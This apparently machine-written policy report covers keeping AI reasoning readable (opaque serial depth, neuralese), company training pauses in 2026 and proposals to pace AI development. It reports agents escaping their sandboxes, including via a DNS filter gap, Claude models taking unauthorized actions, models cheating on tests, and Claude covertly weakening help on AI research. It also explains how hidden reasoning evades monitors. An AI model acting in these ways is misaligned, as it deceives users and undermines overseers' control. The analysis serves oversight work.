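Much of the dispute between Mechanize and Grace is about what counts as success. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible, but think it would be a mistake because it would postpone medical cures and great wealth. That is an objection to wanting a delay and doesn't show that one would fail. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI often make a different error, treating any delay that can't last forever as worthless, though she allows that this may be unfair.

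None of the historical cases shows that people can prevent a valuable technology permanently. The main pause on recombinant DNA lasted seven months, the ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted about three decades, and the restraint on heritable genome editing has lasted about one decade so far. These cases are compatible with Bostrom's conjecture, but they count against the stronger claim that a technology must arrive as soon as it becomes possible.

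The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Biologists used theirs to design safer laboratories and weakened bacteria, though the bacteria later proved hardier than they had thought. Grace's 2015 report illustrates how little such precautions might achieve against a worse threat. If organisms escaped from a laboratory about once a month, safety rules that halved the rate would prevent half the harm from a mild stomach bug. If the first escape would destroy civilization, the same rules would delay the destruction by about a month.

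## The attempt to set a norm that AI reasoning stays readable

In July 2025, 41 AI researchers tried to protect readable reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), they asked AI developers to measure how well people can monitor a model through its written reasoning, and to take any loss into account when deciding what to train and release. They did not ask anyone to give up an architecture, so their request was much looser than that of the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 and named the experiments they wanted to stop.

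### Who signed the 2025 paper and what they asked for

Eleven of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, including Pachocki, and five at Anthropic. Six more were at the UK AI Security Institute, including Tomek Korbak, who later moved to OpenAI. Four other experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed the paper. Nobody from xAI or a Chinese developer signed. The authors wrote as individuals, not necessarily for their employers, so the paper did not bind any company.

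Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why written reasoning is often informative. A transformer sometimes has to write out its reasoning, because a long chain of ordered steps does not fit into one forward pass. It also tends to write out its reasoning when it doesn't have to. The first reason is a firmer basis for monitoring, because a model can't hide steps that it has to write down in words people understand. Whether a model has to write those steps down depends directly on its architecture.

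The authors wanted developers to do three things:

- develop standard tests of monitorability
- publish the results in the safety reports that accompany new models
- use the results when deciding what to train and release

The last of these includes choices about architecture. A developer whose new design lacks readable reasoning "might consider whether to proceed", and should explain its decision in the safety report if it releases the model. In another example, a developer reasonably accepts a small loss of monitorability because a training method makes the model much better behaved.

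The paper warned that latent reasoning models, such as Coconut and Huginn, might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. In response, it called for research, including on designs that keep part of the reasoning visible. It also cautioned that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its current form might rule out better safety methods.

The paper therefore gave little guidance when the news about Astra broke. The people arguing about the model had co-written the warning, according to the headline of Constantin's article. Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Kokotajlo, Nanda and Pachocki had signed it, and Pachocki could defend a small amount of recurrence without contradicting the paper. John Schulman, who had endorsed it, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines, which made the looped Inkling 2 Mini.

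### The industry's own version

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI. Its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommends norms for the whole industry. The brief repeats the calls for published tests and for using them in development decisions. It also advises developers not to train a model's reasoning to "look nice". Until other methods of understanding models provide similar insight, it recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps.

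This is the closest the industry came to a shared position on recurrence before Astra. But the preferences about training and architecture apply only "all else equal", which excludes the cases where competitive pressure matters. The forum does give one example in which a developer might turn down a slight capability gain because it would make the reasoning much harder to read. It gives no such example for a large gain, and it says other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

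### Counting the steps between readable points

A preference for architectures that need written reasoning is hard to apply without a way to measure how much a model needs it. Counting layers is a start, but designers can disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed a more exact measure, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest computation that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next.

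To calculate it, they break the model's work into simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

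- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple function to each result, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies the four values it receives by its weights, adds up the products in two rounds and applies the function again, which takes 4.
- The output unit multiplies and then adds in two rounds, which takes 3.

The depth is therefore at most 9. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion parameters, the depth is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, that comes to 11,662. The one-billion-parameter version has a depth of 4,490 at its own maximum length. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but is only 2.6 times as deep, so making a transformer bigger in the usual way adds depth slowly. All these figures are upper limits, since someone might find how to do the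 same calculation in fewer steps.

Changing the architecture can make a much larger difference:

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | With the number of layers, and very slowly with the length of the text |
| Traditional recurrent network | With the number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Latent chain of thought, as in Coconut | With the number of layers times the number of latent steps |
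| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | Without any limit that depends only on the model's size and the length of the text |

Pressure to cut costs can make models shallower, so not every popular change adds depth. A mixture-of-experts model saves computing power by using only some of its parameters for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for one with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for a similar-sized Gemma model under the same automated method. The comparison favored the mixture-of-experts model because their example had only 28 layers and a short text.

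### What Redwood Research counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested checking whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or whether training pushed the model toward human language there. They accepted that both tests require judgment. Six researchers at Redwood Research set out a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026).

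Redwood Research counts a point as readable if the model produces ordinary tokens there, such as words or code, and learned to use them by imitating material that people can understand. Coconut's latent thoughts fail this test. Several tokens added together also fail, because the result has no clear counterpart in human language. Developers also may not adjust the model by tracing errors back through these points, since that could turn the tokens into a private code.

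For a standard transformer, Redwood gives this approximate formula:

depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

The width is the number of entries in each internal list of numbers, and both logarithms are rounded up. In an invented model with 128 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, so one run through the model takes 11,008 steps. If the model runs all its layers eight times before it produces a token, the depth is 88,064, the same as for an ordinary transformer with 1,024 layers of the same width. That is about five times Redwood's limit of 17,000, which no current open model that reasons in text exceeds.

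Equal depth does not make the two models equally capable. Under Schwethelm and colleagues' formula, running one block eight times is only about as useful for predicting text as having 2.6 different blocks. Depth measures how long a chain of hidden steps could be, not how much useful reasoning the model does in it.

A developer can calculate the measure before training, from the design and the plan for using the model, and can then reject a design before spending much money on it. Tests of monitorability need a finished model, and their results depend on which tasks the testers choose and how hard they push the model to evade monitoring.

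But depth stays the same no matter how much later training changes how a model writes. A model that learned to track the cups in a private code would have exactly the same depth as one that wrote out the letters. The measure therefore doesn't capture the changes in controllability that reinforcement learning can cause.

The depth score can also be too high or hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it runs long sequences of calculations that each take very little compute, and Redwood considers this a flaw in how the score is defined. Kimi-K3, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, has more depth per layer than a standard transformer, and Redwood thinks its higher score reflects a real, though modest, concern.

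### Asking companies to report their depth

Outsiders don't know how deep the leading commercial models are. On September 10, nine days after the first report about Astra, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to publish more about how they trade off performance against monitorability. It made three requests.

Companies would report the approximate range of depths across their strongest models, including research prototypes as well as released products. The rule would apply to general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Redwood wants prototypes included partly because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage. An outside body could check the figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.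 A company could also state its depth as a multiple of a public model's, which would reveal less about the design.

Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the full results and run their own experiments. Each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design was safe enough, and how it weighs performance against readable reasoning. Redwood would like these policies to include rough figures for how many researchers and how much computing power the company devotes to the risky designs.

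The reports would have to cover communication between models too. Agents can pass internal numbers to each other instead of text, and Redwood Research warns that some ways of doing this add little depth while allowing a lot of hidden communication. Efficiency gives companies a reason to try it. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) describes a July study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text and generated at least 70% fewer tokens.

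The proposal would let outsiders see a company moving toward deeper models, but it sets no maximum depth, so the company could report a large increase and carry on. Disclosure would still make violations of a norm easier to see, as publication did for recombinant DNA.

### Banning recurrence or capping depth

Developers could agree on a norm against feeding a model's internal numbers back for more computation without first turning them into words, or on a norm that allows this up to a certain depth.

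Linch, who writes about AI, moderately prefers the ban. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes the readability of written reasoning as an accidental benefit, which a ban would protect. Linch later compares the ban to the norm against nuclear weapons. The smallest nuclear bombs are less powerful than the largest conventional ones, so a rule based on explosive power might seem more logical. But everyone can recognize the line "no nuclear weapons", and if countries accepted small ones in war, they would have no obvious place to stop.

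The argument for capping opaque depth instead of banning recurrence is that oversight depends on depth. Linch accepts that a 128-layer model run eight times is not inherently harder to monitor than a 1,024-layer model run once, but a ban would forbid only the first. It might also forbid a shallow model with two loops, which could have less opaque depth than an ordinary transformer already on the market. A ban would also have to define recurrence carefully, because hybrids such as Qwen 3.5 have recurrent layers too.

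Linch replies that nobody has agreed on a number for the cap, and that outsiders don't know how many layers the leading models have. Without a number, companies have no limit to break. Outsiders also can't check Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Linch thinks companies would resist a limit on layers, and that the limit would add little safety because building a transformer with as many as 1,024 layers is technically hard anyway.

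Choosing a cap on depth would be hard. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice the depth of the deepest open one, which suggests a cap of about 34,000. The hypothetical 128-layer model could then run its layers three times, for a depth of 33,024, but not four. Fabien Roger's standard allows 250 loops of a model as deep as GPT-3, which is about two million steps by Redwood's formula, roughly 60 times the first cap. Irving would probably consider even 34,000 too high to guarantee much.

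Sports authorities combine the two approaches by banning doping and using numerical limits on substances in the blood as tests. Linch points out that people did not accept Lance Armstrong's claim that he had never failed a test as proof that he was clean. AI companies could similarly adopt a norm against hidden recurrence and use a depth limit to decide which cases to investigate. That seems better than either rule alone, because a company that stayed just under the limit would still have to explain why it was adding loops.

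### Why each lab might abandon the norm

A simple invented game shows why agreement on a rule may not be enough. Two labs each choose whether to keep their models' reasoning readable or make it opaque. The numbers are made up, and higher is better. The table gives the result for one lab:

| | Rival stays readable | Rival goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Lab stays readable | 3 | 1 |
| Lab goes opaque | 4 | 2 |

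Going opaque raises a lab's result from 3 to 4 if its rival stays readable, and from 1 to 2 if its rival goes opaque too. Each lab therefore does better by going opaque whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is harsher than Grace's game, where mutual restraint could last.

The result changes if going opaque has a drawback for the lab that does it. Suppose the drawback lowers that lab's payoff by 1.5. Going opaque then gives 2.5 instead of 4 when the rival stays readable, and 0.5 instead of 2 when it doesn't. Staying readable gives 3 and 1 in those cases, so it is always the better choice. The same is true for any reduction greater than 1.

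Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for self-improving AI at OpenAI, thinks monitorability and control will probably soon become a major bottleneck for responsible AI development, because the same degree of misbehavior does more harm in a more capable model. A lab that can't tell what its model is doing would then have to delay releasing it or give it less freedom. The lab would also lose a way to find mistakes. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" before cheating, and note that reading the reasoning helps developers find faults in their own tests.

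The size of this cost is uncertain. A careless lab, unlike a responsible one, might release an opaque model anyway and discover the cost only after an accident. Much of the harm from an accident would also fall on other people, and that harm wouldn't affect the lab's choice unless customers, courts or governments made the lab pay for it. Labs can also give up readability in steps. A second or third loop might bring a useful gain at almost no cost to the lab, so each step could seem worthwhile until the reasoning was no longer informative.

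Repeated play gives labs another reason not to go opaque, but only if they can see what their rivals are doing. Suppose the original game lasts ten rounds, and each lab goes opaque as soon as it finds out that its rival has. A lab that goes opaque at the start gains 1 in every round before its rival reacts and loses 1 in every round afterward. If the rival reacts after one round, the lab loses 8 overall. If the rival takes six rounds, the lab gains 2. Independent reports of the kind Redwood proposes would shorten that delay. They could also prevent a lab from retaliating against something its rival hadn't done, which was Pachocki's stated worry about the news coverage of Astra.

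### Whether readable reasoning is worth defending

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objects to the norm itself. Achiam thinks written reasoning is far too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety, and expects any strategy that depends on keeping it legible to fail eventually. Achiam still considers past efforts to protect that legibility worthwhile, but thinks attempts to make models understandable should go far beyond written reasoning.

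Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that if something is useful and irreplaceable, the fact that it may eventually break is no reason to break it now. Achiam answered that the problem was deeper, because coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique is a bad strategy. Shavit disagreed that the technique was unsound and pointed to research, much of it from OpenAI, that measures how well monitoring works and how far people can rely on it.

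Nanda, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, disagreed with the related view that losing readable reasoning doesn't matter because interpretability research will replace it or because it is already useless. Nanda called readable reasoning the best current tool for safety and for understanding models, and said that losing it would be "a major tragedy". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on a model's internal activity would match or beat those that read its reasoning. Greenblatt doubted that they would be good enough by then, and thought they might do better only because written reasoning had lost nearly all its value.

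Achiam's objection is a persuasive warning against depending on readable reasoning, which the paper's subtitle already describes as fragile, but it is a less persuasive argument for abandoning such reasoning. A temporary safeguard can be worth keeping if developers lose little by it, and the published research on loops suggests that they would not lose much by avoiding deep recurrence, at least in smaller models. If deep recurrence brought large gains, developers would have to forgo them to follow a norm that protected less each year, since models are learning to do more without writing out their reasoning even when their architecture stays the same. The forum's brief allows for this by recommending its architectural preference only until other methods provide similar insight.

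### Commitments by December 2026

Several researchers called for a joint commitment after the news about Astra. Jasmine Wang, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, wanted several labs to commit to avoiding neuralese, and Korbak hoped for a similar agreement. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to organize an industry-wide standard and warned that it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

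No such agreement had become public by early December. The closest thing to a joint safety commitment was an accord that the White House published on September 29. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to independent audits and to internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The commitments Duball describes don't include keeping reasoning readable or limiting depth, so a company could satisfy them while making its models much more opaque.

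In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body could include depth in its tests, but only if its members agreed to reveal enough about their models.

Individual companies have gone further on their own. OpenAI wrote in Astra's safety report that it would not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit, which it did not quantify, unless it had new ways to show that its models were well behaved. Scribner reported on December 8 that Microsoft's draft code of conduct prohibits the company's own models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, quotes the code's reasoning that "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee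 it", but points out that agents can also give ordinary English words their own meanings, which the term "neuralese" does not usually cover.

Microsoft's rule is still a draft, and it applies only to Microsoft, so it is not yet a counterexample to the no-brake premise.

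## Company pauses and the call to pace AI development in 2026

Developers who follow a norm on readable reasoning avoid certain designs. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took the more drastic step of pausing some of their training. Both did so after their own models had got out of test environments, and both resumed most of the work within weeks.

### What OpenAI stopped

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again under tighter restrictions, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research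 environments and monitor more of its training.

The other reason was that OpenAI concluded on August 7 that the model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in OpenAI's safety rules. On August 18 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

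The second pause followed an incident on September 20. An AI agent in a training run was limited to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on DNS, the internet's address system, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. The company ended that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the developer service ran as usual, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

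OpenAI resumed training on October 1. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, counting from the incident itself. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision to halt everything else came on Friday, September 25, so the wider pause probably lasted about six days.

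After the agent escaped, OpenAI planned a new run with more training against that kind of behavior instead of restarting the original one. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases, like those in aviation, as a goal.

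### What Anthropic stopped

Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic supported this argument with a 186-page risk report. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some work.

Its trigger was a set of three incidents in which Claude models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, an outside company had set up the test environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* lists what the company stopped:

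- outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models
- its own tests of those models, briefly
- the riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models, for several weeks

Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic described the pause, though some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams had stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. For a company that sells products, halting new features may have been a bigger sacrifice than pausing training.

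### "Pacing the Frontier"

Pacing means deliberately matching the speed of AI development to the state of safety work. On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). In automated development, AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

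akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day it came out. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous:

| Employer | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

The number of signatures soon passed 1,200, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Joshua Achiam and Neel Nanda also signed, although they disagree about whether readable reasoning is worth defending. Signers could want the ability to slow AI development without agreeing on which danger makes it necessary.

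*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement's signatories want tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. This is a smaller request than the statement's reception might suggest. Unlike the biologists who called for a pause in 1974, the signatories promised nothing about their own work and addressed their request to a government.

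Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) helps explain why they went to Washington. It describes a growing consensus among the people building AI that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. The claim about acting alone is too strong for short pauses, since OpenAI paused twice on its own initiative, without an agreement that bound its rivals. Those pauses don't show whether it could have sustained a six-month one.

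### Pachocki's case for slowing down while racing

In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki gives the fullest account of why someone who helps run a leading lab wants the industry to slow down. The essay starts with the problem of generalization. Developers train a model to behave well in the situations they can think of, but a smarter model will meet situations less and less like those. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how its values will carry over, so developers have to rely on watching its actions and its reasoning, and the reasoning is getting harder to watch.

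Pachocki expects the current speed of progress to be sustainable up to the point of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He thinks the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need capable AI to protect infrastructure from other AI, but he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He wants companies to turn their voluntary safety policies into widely mandated safety bars, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until those exist, he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace".

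Yet the same essay says that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Pachocki stresses that he does not think greatly accelerating the research is the right choice for the field as a whole. He gives a similar reason for OpenAI's decision around 2017 to seek far more computing power than planned. The company believed it could not otherwise stay at the frontier and influence how advanced AI turned out.

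Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds the argument circular, because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. The part about slowing down is at least consistent, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still prefer racing to slowing down alone. But that preference limits the value of promises to slow down voluntarily, because a company that has to stay at the frontier can pause only for as long as its position allows. If its rivals reason the same way, the pauses will be short.

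The essay also contains a little evidence that companies choose which capabilities to develop, even if competition narrows the choice. Pachocki thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but the company does not prioritize this because it considers self-improvement and automated safety research more urgent.

### Promises that depend on rivals, and the cost of waiting

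In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. This commitment applied to Astra, and the August measures partly carried it out. Research on Astra had to move to more secure systems, and much of it stayed paused until the move was complete.

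But OpenAI had also weakened its commitments in that version. It said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to remain more protective than that developer. OpenAI could therefore do less than it had originally committed to when competition was strongest. Anthropic's position in August was conditional in a different way, since it treated a pause as unnecessary as long as its other safeguards worked.

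By early September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which added to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes them as trying to convince investors that their growth justifies unprecedented spending while assuring governments that they are being careful. The two sometimes balanced these aims differently. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic, whose customers had complained that its models refused too many legitimate requests, said its updated models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions.

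Anthropic's securities filing of November 2 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A company with commitments that large needs its revenue to keep growing. Pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks would barely affect that growth, because the same chips can do other work. A pause of a year or more in building better models could leave the company paying for computing it had little use for. Financial pressure is therefore a much better argument against long pauses than against short ones.

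### Pacing by compute, loss or capability

Computing power is the simplest thing for a pacing agreement to measure, because a company can calculate how many operations a training run will take before it starts. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, relays a disclosure from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted these models.

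This happens because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration. The researcher is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone.

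OpenAI proposed that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that each commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. On November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released perplexity figures for OpenAI's models, measured before reinforcement learning, accepting that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

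The table uses the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into a number of equally likely next tokens, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
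| The range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences look tiny, but the step from the third row to the last is about the same size as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so small measurement errors would matter a great deal. The results also depend on the text used for testing. Raschka (2026) reports in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI measured how well its models predict code they had not seen in training. Other developers' results would be comparable only if they used the same test and kept it out of their own training data.

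Anthropic responded on December 4 with its own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which is a drawback if loss is used as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

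Lorica highlights two problems Anthropic sees with such a limit. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also spend the waiting period finding better ways to train. The limit would then hold for a while, but companies might advance very quickly once it rose.

The first problem also applies to architecture. OpenAI says that chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity, so a loss limit would not measure what a model gains by writing out its reasoning. It could also miss some of what hidden reasoning adds. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* reports that a looped model can predict text worse than a deeper model without loops and still reason better. A company near its limit could choose the looped design and get better reasoning at a higher loss, which the limit would permit. Unless the agreement also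 covered hidden depth, a limit on loss might encourage designs that worry people who want reasoning to stay readable.

Testing capability directly would detect gains from any source, but only after a company has trained the model. Models also already score near the maximum on many of the usual benchmarks, and a test covers only the abilities its designers thought of. Pachocki's plan to combine loss with other measurements is therefore sensible, though each added measurement gives companies something more to dispute.

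OpenAI built on the proposal on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while also calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The company wants the first shared check to assess how well people can monitor a model. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence a company would need to pass the check. Until someone specifies both, no one can judge whether a company is complying.

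### Anthropic's limits on AI research with Claude

A company can also try to slow other people's AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the system card mentioned that the models would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and help less effectively with them, without telling the user. A researcher might therefore have received poor advice about an experiment with no way of knowing why.

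The policy caused an outcry, and Anthropic apologized within days for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Visible safeguards are easier for users to probe, so they take longer to make robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and flag fewer innocent requests. Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards to release the model quickly.

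Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. It now sends flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and shows the user each time it does so. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

The restriction has an obvious weakness as a way of pacing AI development. It makes one strong model less useful to outside researchers, who still get help from Opus 4.8 and can turn to other companies' models. It also leaves Anthropic's own research untouched. If it worked perfectly, it would slow competitors and widen Anthropic's lead, so a competitor could reasonably regard it as a commercial tactic. The reaction shows that a restraint is much harder to accept when the company imposing it gives up little.

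### Delayed runs and continuing progress

The pauses clearly delayed particular training runs. OpenAI abandoned one run, held back its largest, and stopped many smaller ones until it had moved them to safer systems. Evidence that the pauses delayed capability gains overall is much harder to find.

In mid-August, OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began tracking the number in January 2025, according to figures that Kahn reports. By then its research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, since a thousand small tests may matter less than one large run. But it shows that researchers still had plenty to do after the company stopped some reinforcement learning.

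Companies also kept developing new models. OpenAI released Astra sixteen days after announcing the first pause, and by late November its published curve included GPT-6.2 Astra and a newer internal model. OpenAI described "a steep acceleration" in its models' losses during 2026, according to overfeed.news. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, 机器之心 reports.

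Outsiders can't tell whether these models would have come sooner or been better without the pauses, because neither company has published its original schedule. Some of the models' abilities probably came mostly from work finished before the summer. Still, any lasting effect on the pace of progress should be visible in the two curves, and neither company has pointed to one.

The pauses are too short to be a counterexample to the no-brake premise, which would take years of forgone performance. OpenAI's two pauses total about 25 days, even counting the second from the day of the incident. Each also ended once the company was satisfied with its security, a much easier condition to meet than understanding a model's goals. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. A pause that lasted until monitoring had caught up with the models would be a more serious test, particularly if a rival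 pulled ahead in the meantime.

Some of the safeguards that came out of the pauses may slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. With a fixed budget, that leaves about a sixth less for the monitored work while the monitoring continues, whereas a 25-day pause takes up about 7% of one year.

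## What laws and governments can restrict

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and resume. A law could hold every developer in a country to the same limit, which is why some of these companies' leaders want governments to make safety standards mandatory. Lawmakers could limit the computing power used in training, the release of finished models, the traits a model shows, or research itself. The rules in force by December 2026 mostly concern compute, reporting and release, and would do little to slow a move to more expressive models. Restrictions on traits or research could slow it much more, but they exist only as proposals.

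### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer may exceed this threshold, but must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer operations in this category for other reasons, such as its abilities or its number of users.

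Developers can estimate the figure before training starts. A transformer needs about six operations per parameter for every training token, two to make the prediction and four to trace the error back. A model with 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) trained on 10¹³ tokens (ten trillion) therefore takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below the threshold. If the developer runs every layer three times, the total triples to 1.8 × 10²⁵ and the model falls under the extra duties. It still has 10¹¹ parameters, so a law based on parameter counts would treat the two versions alike.

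The table adds two designs from the research on recurrence and hybrids, assuming that their results would hold for a model this large.

| Design | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Every layer run three times | 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
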